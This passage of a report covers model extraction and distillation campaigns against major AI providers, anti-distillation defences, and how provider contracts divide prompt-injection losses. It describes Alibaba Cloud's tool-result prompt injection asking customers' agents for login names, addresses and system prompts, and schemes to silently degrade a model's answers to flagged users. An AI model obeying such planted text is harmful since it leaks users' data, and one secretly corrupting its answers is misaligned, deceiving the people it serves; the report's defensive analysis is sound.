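Under the second arrangement, a patient shopper could still find the lowest price by raising an offer a little at a time, so the shop would also have to limit the number of offers.

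The Fable 5.2 prompt reportedly describes a block on commands that delete files on a user's own computer, which return an error until the user approves them. Knowing about this block doesn't help anyone get past it. The prompt also reportedly includes a rule that the model must refuse bank transfers even when the user authorises them. Unless software also blocks the transfers, that rule depends on the model following it.

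### Customers' own tuned models

Some customers *fine-tune* a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. If the provider hosts the tuned model and the customer's product shows users only text, the methods that rely on scores won't work through that product.

A customer that hosts its own model has more to protect. *What do your logits know?* notes that vLLM, a popular hosting program, can return any number of scores. Chen and Gong demonstrated their leak on vLLM and two similar programs, SGLang and llama.cpp. A company that gives outsiders direct access to such a server is in the position OpenAI was in before March 2024 and has to restrict scores and logit bias itself.

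The final layer can be worth more to an attacker when a customer has started from an open model, as many do, because anyone can download that model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, who extracted a private final layer added to a public model. An attacker who does this has the entire model, unless the customer's training also changed the earlier layers, in which case those changes would stay hidden.

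Finlayson and colleagues add that outsiders with access to scores might be able to tell when a customer has retrained its model, and roughly how. They suggest that LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning, would leave a recognisable trace, but they leave a practical method for finding it to future work.

These are all experimental results or proposals, and none of the studies documents the theft of a customer's tuned model. OWASP dropped model theft from its top ten in 2025. A customer that exposes only the model's text output blocks attacks that use the model's scores, but not distillation.

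## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

A competitor who distils a model needs only its answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were collecting those answers on a large scale to train other models. Providers can detect some of these campaigns but haven't found a way to stop them, and the defences also burden honest customers.

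### What the providers disclosed in February 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
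| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. The three campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account. Some accounts probably had far more, but a busy programmer could reach the average in ordinary use.

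Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies saw the same actors in some cases. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims.

OpenAI had made its accusation on February 12 in a memo to the US House committee on China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI told the committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used outside routing services to hide where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers, and said the practice had become more sophisticated even though it was closing accounts that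 broke its terms. Bloomberg's report doesn't give the number of accounts or queries, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

On the same day, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The questions covered many kinds of task, which suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world but did not name any.

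### The September advisory and the Chinese replies

The US government took up the accusation in April, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In July, Washington threatened sanctions over claims that companies such as Moonshot had copied American models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied days later that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Borrowing does run both ways, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. But developers publish open models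 for others to use, so this is weak evidence of covert copying.

US and Chinese officials also discussed distillation privately in Chengdu that month. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the Americans warned some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, the Chinese said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitment.

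On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

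The advisory lists the models each company is supposed to have used. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls this list unusually specific. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 first came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as printed can't all be right. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download, so Moonshot would not have had to evade any restrictions to use it.

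### Why ordinary answers make good training data

To distil a model from its text, a developer collects questions and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student's parameters to make those answers more likely. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces this sum:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds about 0.1. The student uses the same parameters for every answer in the collection, so a change to them that helps with many answers often also helps with questions nobody asked the teacher.

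A distillation dataset can be small. AsiaOne reports that a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it as often as they like.

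A teacher model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. Those grades can serve as rewards in the student's reinforcement learning.

Filtering individual answers can't prevent distillation, because ordinary customers and distillers want the same text. If the household-goods shop asks for a clear reply to a shopper about a late parcel, the reply contains nothing forbidden, yet it would also help to train a small support model. The provider can't see what the recipient later does with it. To make answers useless for training, the provider would have to remove much of what the shop is paying for.

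### Looking for patterns across accounts

Providers therefore look at many requests together. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning is unremarkable by itself, but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for heavy traffic on a few subjects, repetitive wording, and content that would be especially valuable for training.

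An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. According to CyberInsider, the advisory also lists automated activity around the clock and single accounts used from several internet addresses.

Honest businesses can produce similar patterns. The shop's agent sends thousands of similar requests, day and night, from the same few templates. Because distillers are rare, even an accurate classifier could flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose 100 accounts in 100,000 belong to distillers, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. The provider could demand more evidence before acting, but that would give distillers more time to collect answers. Neither Anthropic nor Google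 gave error rates for its detection systems in the February disclosures.

Identity checks are meant to keep fraudulent accounts from opening. Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and start-ups, the routes resellers had exploited most. Students and new companies must now prove more before they can use the model. The checks also have to keep up with resellers, who replaced banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

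A provider sees only its own traffic, and the advisory describes systems that switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Anthropic has begun sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities, and the agencies want more such sharing. But SecureWorld notes that rival companies have no established way to do this, and that the advisory doesn't suggest who should run such a system or what legal protection participants would have. Sharing could also cause an honest customer to lose access to several providers at once if they all acted on the same false alarm.

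### Hiding the reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful for training a student model because it contains the method as well as the result, so providers hide it or replace it with a summary.

*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences that change or withhold a model's output, and most failed against even simple distillation. Paraphrasing the answers gave no meaningful protection. Removing the reasoning from the output was the only defence that substantially weakened reasoning in the student, the model trained on those outputs, and it didn't affect the student's other abilities.

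Summarising a model's reasoning protects it less than removing it completely. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models trained on summarised reasoning still gained appreciable ability, even without selecting the most useful examples. A distiller can also ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction may differ from how the model reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

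Further training weakens the defence again. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises researchers for testing students immediately after distillation. When the students went on to reinforcement learning, data that was easy to get from existing services improved their reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. This is probably because a student with a rough idea of the method can improve by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Like static tests of prompt injection, the earlier tests measured the defence before the attacker had finished.

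An honest customer who sees only a summary has less information for working out why something failed. If the shop's agent refused a valid refund, the summary might leave out the step where the agent went wrong.

### Answers that are hard to learn from

Some researchers try to alter the answers so that people can use them but students learn little from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as two conditions:

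accuracy of a student trained on normal answers − accuracy of a student trained on altered answers > *δ*

accuracy of the teacher's normal answers − accuracy of its altered answers ≤ *ε*

The provider wants *δ* to be large and *ε* small. For example, altered answers might lower a student's score by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 40%, but lower the teacher's score for customers by only one, from 90% to 89%.

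*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) was an early proof of concept, and several other methods followed. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) compares some of them with its own method.

| Method | How it alters the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Uses a stand-in for the student to choose tokens that are harder to learn from | Slows the service, needs memory for a second model, and sometimes produces nonsense |
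| DOGe | Retrains the teacher to write text that is harder to learn from | Makes the teacher worse, and any adjustment requires retraining |
| Trace rewriting | Has a second model rewrite the reasoning | Delays the answer |
| Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style steering | Changes the style of the reasoning, for suspected distillers only | Needs a reliable way to identify distillers |

Their method relies on earlier evidence that students gain much of their improvement by copying a teacher's style. They had Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, answer the same questions in its normal style and in a disruptive one. The average difference in its internal activity gave them a direction, *v*, that leads from one style to the other. When a suspect account sends a request, the software shifts the model's internal vector *x* at each token:

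*x*′ = *x* + *α*‖*x*‖*v*

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of the vector *x*, *v* has length 1, and *α* sets the strength of the shift. With *α* at 0.1, the shift is a tenth as long as *x*. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used four styles: informal thinking aloud, a digression into an irrelevant problem, a wrong approach that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. The server picks one for each request using a secret key, so the same question can get responses in different styles.

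They report that this consistently reduced what student models learned, added little computation and left the answers largely correct. But they assumed a detector and did not build one, so the method is subject to every false alarm described above. It is also kept secret, because they want distillers to spend money collecting the text and discover only after training that it is of little use. An honest customer flagged by mistake wouldn't be told either, and would get a correct answer containing a pointless digression, which he would pay for if he were billed by the token.

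It is unclear how long such defences would last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a defence is probably ineffective if a distiller can approximately reconstruct the reasoning from the released text, which may be possible when the text is in an odd style. It suggests designing defences around whole batches of queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can work against one kind of distiller and fail against another, so researchers who don't specify the attacker are likely to overestimate it. According to the advisory, Chinese companies already look for countermeasures by checking the quality of what they collect.

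Providers are nonetheless moving in this direction. The Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", but doesn't explain them. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning. According to SecureWorld, they advise providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but not the account holder. SecureWorld adds that legitimate heavy users who read this advice might wonder whether their own answers have been altered.

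### Fable 5's visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic had already learned how customers react to secret changes. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the 319-page system card described both visible and hidden restrictions. The safeguards against distillation were visible to users, as were those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The hidden restrictions applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them.

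Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, according to which Anthropic would quietly make Fable less effective for those requests by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly modifying its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison objected to a model silently corrupting its replies to protect its maker's goals.

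Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard and learn to get around it, so the safeguard has to block a broader range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to keep false alarms rare, but now called that the wrong trade-off.

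The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts Anthropic's reasoning about false alarms but thinks secrecy was worse. If a provider secretly alters three requests in 10,000, every customer who gets a strange answer about machine learning can suspect sabotage. He would prefer ten times as many visible fallbacks. He estimated that roughly 5% of an ordinary user's requests triggered Fable's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and frontier development. That estimate doesn't cover distillation, and neither he nor the quoted passage gives a rate for it.

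Falling back to Opus 4.8 can reduce a customer's security as well as quality. In Anthropic's coding test, Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack than Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart. Fable's customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which for the shop would include the contents of its shoppers' emails.

The visible safeguards apparently did not stop distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

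### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to customers' agents

In December 2026, a prompt injection was used as a measure against suspected abuse. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer was managing his Alibaba Cloud account through an AI agent and the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some requests returned a block of English text addressed to the agent instead of the usual result.

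The text asked the agent to send the computer's login name, its internet address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools. The developer's requests didn't require any of this information. He didn't supply it, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

On December 2, Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a control against suspected automated abuse. It said it had wanted the details only to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use, and did not mention distillation. The company promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malice, and to stop sending them as prompts.

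This explanation doesn't cover The Hacker News's finding that the text came back even for a single request, provided the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. The earlier hour of heavy use might have caused the developer's set-up to be flagged. The tests came from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's own service.

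A customer would normally trust an error message from its own cloud company. This one arrived as a tool result, which is also how outside attackers deliver indirect injections. An agent that obeyed it would have disclosed its system prompt, and perhaps private details, to a company that was supposed to be serving the customer.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these sources have an interest in how much distillation is thought to matter, as does Anthropic, which supports restrictions on selling chips to China and argues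 that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

The accused companies seem to have found the data valuable. MiniMax probably wouldn't have paid for 13 million exchanges, or switched to a new Claude model within a day, if the data had been of little use. DeepSeek, whose R1 model started the argument, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. It could still have gained a lot, since the university team in Shanghai needed only about 5,000 answers, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

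The dispute over cost is similar. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on training V3, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call this misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Even at a dollar each, buying 150,000 exchanges would have added only $150,000, or less than 3%. The omission is large only if it includes what American companies spent developing the models that produced the answers. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did no independent accounting.

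Even Kratsios, one of the American accusers, wrote in his April memo that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They can still "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillers also need their own chips to train the student model, and engineers who can use the data.

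The public evidence suggests that distillation helped, but doesn't establish that it was the main cause. Measuring its share would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is difficult to measure from outside. A provider would have the same difficulty putting a price on its loss.

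## How standard contracts divide the loss

Most businesses that buy access to a model accept the provider's standard terms, which set out who pays for which kind of loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect customers against copyright and similar claims, but their terms leave most or all of the cost of a successful prompt injection with the customer.

### What the providers promise

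A business contract can protect a customer mainly through warranties and indemnities. A *warranty* is an enforceable promise about the product, and an *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from a named kind of claim. A *liability cap* limits how much the injured party can recover from the other.

OpenAI's terms are spread over two documents. The current version of the main agreement, which replaced one from May 2025, is dated January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms. ConductAtlas gives the same twelve-month liability cap as the May 2025 version, and the exceptions it quotes from the current version in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) also match the older text. The other details of the main agreement below come from the May 2025 version. The second document, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dates from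 November 13, 2026 and adds rules for particular products. The table compares both documents with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google Cloud's terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Main agreement May 2025, replaced January 1, 2026; service terms November 13, 2026 | June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas | Service terms, with changes logged up to July 29, 2026 |
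| Security | Follows a separate list of security measures; supplies an audit report once a year on request | Protects customers' content with at least reasonable care; adds a data processing addendum | Sets out its security duties in a data processing addendum |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims over the service and its output | Intellectual property claims over the service, its training data and its output | Intellectual property claims over output and training data |
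| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Based on 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas |
| Agents and outputs | Customer answers for what OpenAI's agents do and must oversee them | No clause on agents; customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and need human review | Defines "AI Agents" as systems that act on the customer's behalf |
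| Competing models | Forbids training them on output, with exceptions for some internal classifiers and for OpenAI's own tuning service | Forbids training them | Forbids training them, and forbids using output to replace a Google model |

The warranties are limited. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Anthropic makes no promise about performance and supplies its services "as is", so the customer accepts them with any faults.

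The indemnities are worth much more, but they cover a different risk, intellectual property claims. If a publisher sued the shop because its support agent had copied a protected text into a reply, the provider would normally defend the shop and pay any damages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps that obligation. The indemnity wouldn't apply if a shopper sued because the agent had emailed his address to a stranger. Google Cloud's additional indemnity includes Gemini Enterprise, its platform for building and running agents, but Google Cloud describes that indemnity, too, as cover for intellectual property claims.

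### Clauses on agents

OpenAI's two documents and Anthropic's commercial terms do not contain the phrase "prompt injection". The ban on reverse engineering in OpenAI's agreement explicitly covers "model extraction or stealing attacks", which harm OpenAI, but the agreement has no matching clause to protect customers from prompt injection.

OpenAI added its clause on agents on September 30, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The clause covers "dots", OpenAI's autonomous agents, and related features. The customer decides what access and authority an agent gets, and is responsible for its actions, the content it shares and the payments it makes. The customer must also oversee the agent in a way that suits the task, including by setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications".

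A customer who lets an agent work unattended could easily fail to meet that last duty. The clause doesn't require the customer to approve each message, and "appropriate to the task" can be read to allow spot checks. After a loss, however, OpenAI could argue that the customer should have reviewed the message that leaked the data.

The shop built its support agent using OpenAI's API, so the clause on dots may not apply. The older agreement leads to much the same result through more general terms, which make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by its application's users, and for all use of the model's output.

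Anthropic also relies on general wording. Its commercial terms define outputs as the responses its services generate, which seems to include requests to call tools. On that reading, the shop must decide whether a person should check the agent's request to send an email before the software carries it out. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are more direct and make individual users responsible for the actions Claude takes for them.

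Google Cloud began earlier, adding terms for agentic services in April 2025 and a definition of those services early in 2026, according to its change log.

OpenAI separately warns customers that they connect ChatGPT to outside applications at their own risk and should enable only applications they know and trust. This advice is sensible protection against malicious applications, but it helps less when a trustworthy mail application delivers a hostile email, because the danger comes from the sender.

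### Shared work and unshared loss

Cloud companies have long described their arrangement with customers as *shared responsibility*, meaning that the provider secures the service it runs and the customer secures what it builds on top. Anthropic divided the work of protecting agents in much the same way in its submission to NIST.

If the provider and the customer both do the work their contract assigns them and an attack still succeeds, neither has breached the contract, and the customer bears the loss. This is a fairly small problem for ordinary cloud storage, because a system that both sides have configured correctly rarely exposes files to outsiders. It is a bigger problem for language models, which can follow planted instructions even when both sides have configured everything correctly.

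Buying through an intermediary adds another contract, as when a shop uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for such platforms and require customers to follow the platform's agreement as well. After an incident, the shop might have to work out whether the model, Amazon's hosting or its own software failed before it knew which company to approach.

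### Why a successful injection may breach nothing

To recover damages under a contract, the shop generally has to identify a promise that the provider broke. The theft by email is a hard case because the provider has an answer for each promise the shop would be most likely to cite.

- **Performance:** OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation. OpenAI's public position is that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, so a model that occasionally obeys planted text is behaving as described. Even if a published attack success rate counted as documentation, a rate of 2% leaves room for the attack that hit the shop.
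- **Security:** OpenAI promises to follow a list of security measures. A thief who broke into OpenAI's servers might expose a failure to do so. The author of the hostile email never touched those servers and got past no password.
- **Confidentiality:** Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise to protect the text that customers send them. But the model returned its output to the shop, which was entitled to receive it. The shop's own mail tool then sent the records to the attacker.

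OpenAI's disclaimer makes the shop's position worse. OpenAI accepts no liability for customer content or third-party content, including any "security failures" that the content causes. Customer content includes everything the customer feeds to the model, so the email became the shop's content under the contract when the shop's software put it into the model's input, even though a stranger wrote it. This disclaimer is the closest thing in OpenAI's agreement to a clause on prompt injection.

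A customer would have a better argument if the provider had made a more specific promise. Suppose the provider's documentation said that a classifier screened every tool call, but the classifier had been off for a week. The customer could then point to a material difference between the documentation and the service. It would still have to find out that the classifier was off, and that might appear only in the provider's records.

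A customer's claim looks stronger when the provider hosts the assistant itself. In EchoLeak, Microsoft had built and run the whole product, so a customer couldn't have caused the failure by connecting the wrong tool. But the customer still needs a promise in the contract that covers the failure.

### The shop's loss in money

Suppose the shop pays its provider €5,000 a month, and the theft of its customer records costs it €2 million. After a full year, it has paid €60,000, which is also the cap. If it proves a breach, it can recover at most 3% of its loss and bears at least €1.94 million itself.

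Smaller or newer customers do worse, because the cap depends on what they have already paid:

| Situation | Most the shop can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No breach of contract | Nothing | 0% |
| Breach in a beta product from Anthropic | $1,000 | About 0.05% |
| Breach after three months as a customer | €15,000 | 0.75% |
| Breach after twelve months | €60,000 | 3% |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct by OpenAI | The loss it can prove | Up to 100% |

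Besides capping their liability, OpenAI and Anthropic exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic also lists lost revenue, goodwill and data. If €1.5 million of the shop's loss came from shoppers who stopped buying, only the remaining €500,000 would count. That is still far above the cap, so the exclusion wouldn't change how much the shop could recover. It would matter in a smaller incident. If the shop spent €10,000 on notifying its customers and lost €40,000 in sales, the full €50,000 would fall within the cap, but only the €10,000 would count.

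OpenAI excludes indirect losses, but the customer can claim them if OpenAI failed to follow its security measures or broke its duty of confidentiality. The cap on the total still applies in both cases, so the shop would recover no more than €60,000.

OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, meaning a serious departure from ordinary care. Leaving a known and dangerous flaw unrepaired for many months might qualify. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception and leave only the indemnities uncapped. Local law may override either contract.

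Making a claim also costs money. Anthropic's European customers must first try to settle, and after 45 days either side can take the dispute to a single arbitrator in Dublin. If the shop had a one-in-four chance of proving a breach worth €60,000, its claim would be worth €15,000 on average before legal fees. Customers also give up the right to join a class action, so if one hostile text deceived the agents of a thousand shops, the shops couldn't pursue Anthropic together. OpenAI bars class actions too, but its agreement groups similar arbitration claims into batches when at least 25 claimants use the same or similar lawyers.

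The cap depends on the customer's fees, not on what the agent can reach. An agent that can open one order at a time and an agent that can export the whole database might each cost €5,000 a month to run, and both customers would get the same €60,000 cap. To raise its cap to €2 million through fees alone, the shop would have to spend about €167,000 a month. If it halved its bill by switching to a cheaper model, it would also halve its cap.

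### When the customer has to pay the provider

The shop might also owe money to its provider. The shoppers whose addresses leaked have no contract with the company that developed the model, but they might sue that company, perhaps arguing that it supplied an unsafe product.

Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI against outside claims related to the customer's application or content. That would seem to include a lawsuit about the shop's support agent. Anthropic asks for similar protection against claims related to data the customer supplied, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law. The cap doesn't apply to either obligation.

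If shoppers won €300,000 from the provider, the shop might therefore have to reimburse the provider in full and pay its legal costs, while the shop's own claim against the provider would be capped at €60,000. The contract could thus increase the shop's loss as well as limit what it recovers. This is less certain than the 3% figure, because it depends on what the shoppers alleged and whether a court would enforce the clause. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's customers must likewise defend Google if a third party sues over the customers' data or applications.

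The provider can also cut off the service during an incident. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is an attack on its services, and accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI may similarly suspend access in a security emergency, but promises reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. Suspending access quickly could prevent further theft, but a shop that had replaced its support staff with the agent would have nobody to answer worried shoppers.

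### Products still in testing

Protection is weakest for new products, and companies often release agents as previews or betas first. Anthropic's service-specific terms limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and offer no indemnity for them. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and warns that they haven't gone through the same security measures and audits as its other products.

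Claude for Chrome was in beta when Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could make it read a user's mail. If Anthropic's beta clause applied, a company that lost data this way could recover at most $1,000, even though the flaw was an ordinary programming error that Anthropic could have fixed.

Such terms are defensible because customers get early access and know the product is unfinished. They become harder to defend as a beta goes on for months and employees start to use it for real work. Customers can limit their exposure by keeping beta agents away from confidential data, a precaution the security evidence also supports.

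### The bans on copying

In distillation, the provider is the injured party, and the contract gives it rights against the customer. All three companies forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Google Cloud also forbids using output to replace a Google model, directly or indirectly. If the shop saved a year of Gemini's replies and trained a small support model on them to reduce its bill, it would probably break this rule, even though it doesn't plan to sell AI. Google permits distillation through its own tools, which keeps the customer on a Google model.

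These bans are easy to break in secret and hard to enforce. The companies that Anthropic accused in February bought access through resellers with fraudulent accounts, so Anthropic might struggle even to prove who had accepted its terms. Providers mostly enforce the bans by closing accounts. Google can suspend a customer on suspicion alone, which gives honest customers another reason to worry about false alarms.

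The cap may even protect a customer that distils the provider's model. Anthropic's cap applies to both sides, and its only exception is for indemnities. On the wording alone, a customer that spent $150,000 collecting answers to train a rival model would owe Anthropic no more than $150,000 in damages, however valuable the rival model was. A court might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate wrongdoing, and Anthropic can still ask for an order to stop the copying. OpenAI's cap addresses the problem more directly because it doesn't apply to wilful misconduct by either party.

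### The case for leaving the loss with customers

Online services normally cap their liability. ConductAtlas finds clauses of this general type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Being common doesn't make these clauses fair, but AI providers also have reasons for capping liability that are specific to prompt injection.

The customer decides how much damage an injection can do. The provider doesn't know whether its model is summarising recipes or handling medical files, and it can't stop the shop from giving an agent every customer record. If the provider paid for all losses, a careless customer would get the convenience of a powerful agent without the risk. A shop that bore its own losses would have a reason to restrict the order tool, which is one of the settings that can limit the damage from an injection.

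Full cover would also raise prices. If 1% of customers like the shop suffered a €2 million loss each year, the average loss would be €20,000 per customer. To cover this, the provider would have to raise a €60,000 annual bill by at least a third. A customer whose agent could never lose more than a few hundred euros would pay the same increase, unless the provider inspected every customer's set-up and priced each one separately.

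Injection could also cause losses for many customers at once, because they use the same model. If a single injected text cost a thousand shops €2 million each, the total would be €2 billion, while those shops together paid €60 million in fees. A provider that had promised to cover their losses might fail, leaving every customer without service or compensation.

### The case against it

Giving the customer nearly all the financial risk of the model is odd, because the customer knows the least about it. The customer can't repair or inspect the model, and often can't tell which safeguards protect its own agent.

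The cap also weakens the link between the harm a flaw causes and what the provider pays. The provider owes at most €60,000, whether the flaw costs the shop €100,000 or €2 million. Providers still have commercial reasons to improve, because they compete on injection benchmarks. Anthropic made Opus 5 much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 while offering terms of this kind, which is good evidence against the claim that capped liability removes the incentive to invest. Competition gives less protection against problems that customers never hear about or that don't appear in a benchmark.

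Providers already accept uncapped liability for copyright claims over training data, because customers can't check whether the data infringed. One could argue that providers should also cover prompt injection, since customers can't check how vulnerable a model is to it either. The comparison has limits, because a copyright case moves slowly and the provider controls the defence, while an attacker can cause an injection at will. A dishonest customer could even plant a malicious email and claim the loss.

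The copyright indemnity suggests a possible compromise. OpenAI withholds it from customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A provider could similarly offer limited cover for losses from prompt injection to customers who switched on its safeguards, kept logs and gave their agents narrow permissions. The provider would then pay for some failures of the part it controls, and customers would have a financial reason to secure the rest. The provider could also cap its total payout across all customers so that a single attack could not bankrupt it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms include no such cover.

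I find the argument for some cap on liability convincing, since no provider could safely insure every database its customers connect. The case for a cap of twelve months' fees is much weaker when the provider already knew about a flaw that the customer could not have discovered.

### What a larger customer can change

Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate changes to the standard terms. Under the May 2025 agreement, a signed order form takes priority over OpenAI's other terms, and most later updates don't affect it. Anthropic accepts changes that both parties sign. The US government already buys on adapted terms. The federal version of Anthropic's contract, for example, requires federal bodies to comply only with federal law when they carry out their data processing duties.

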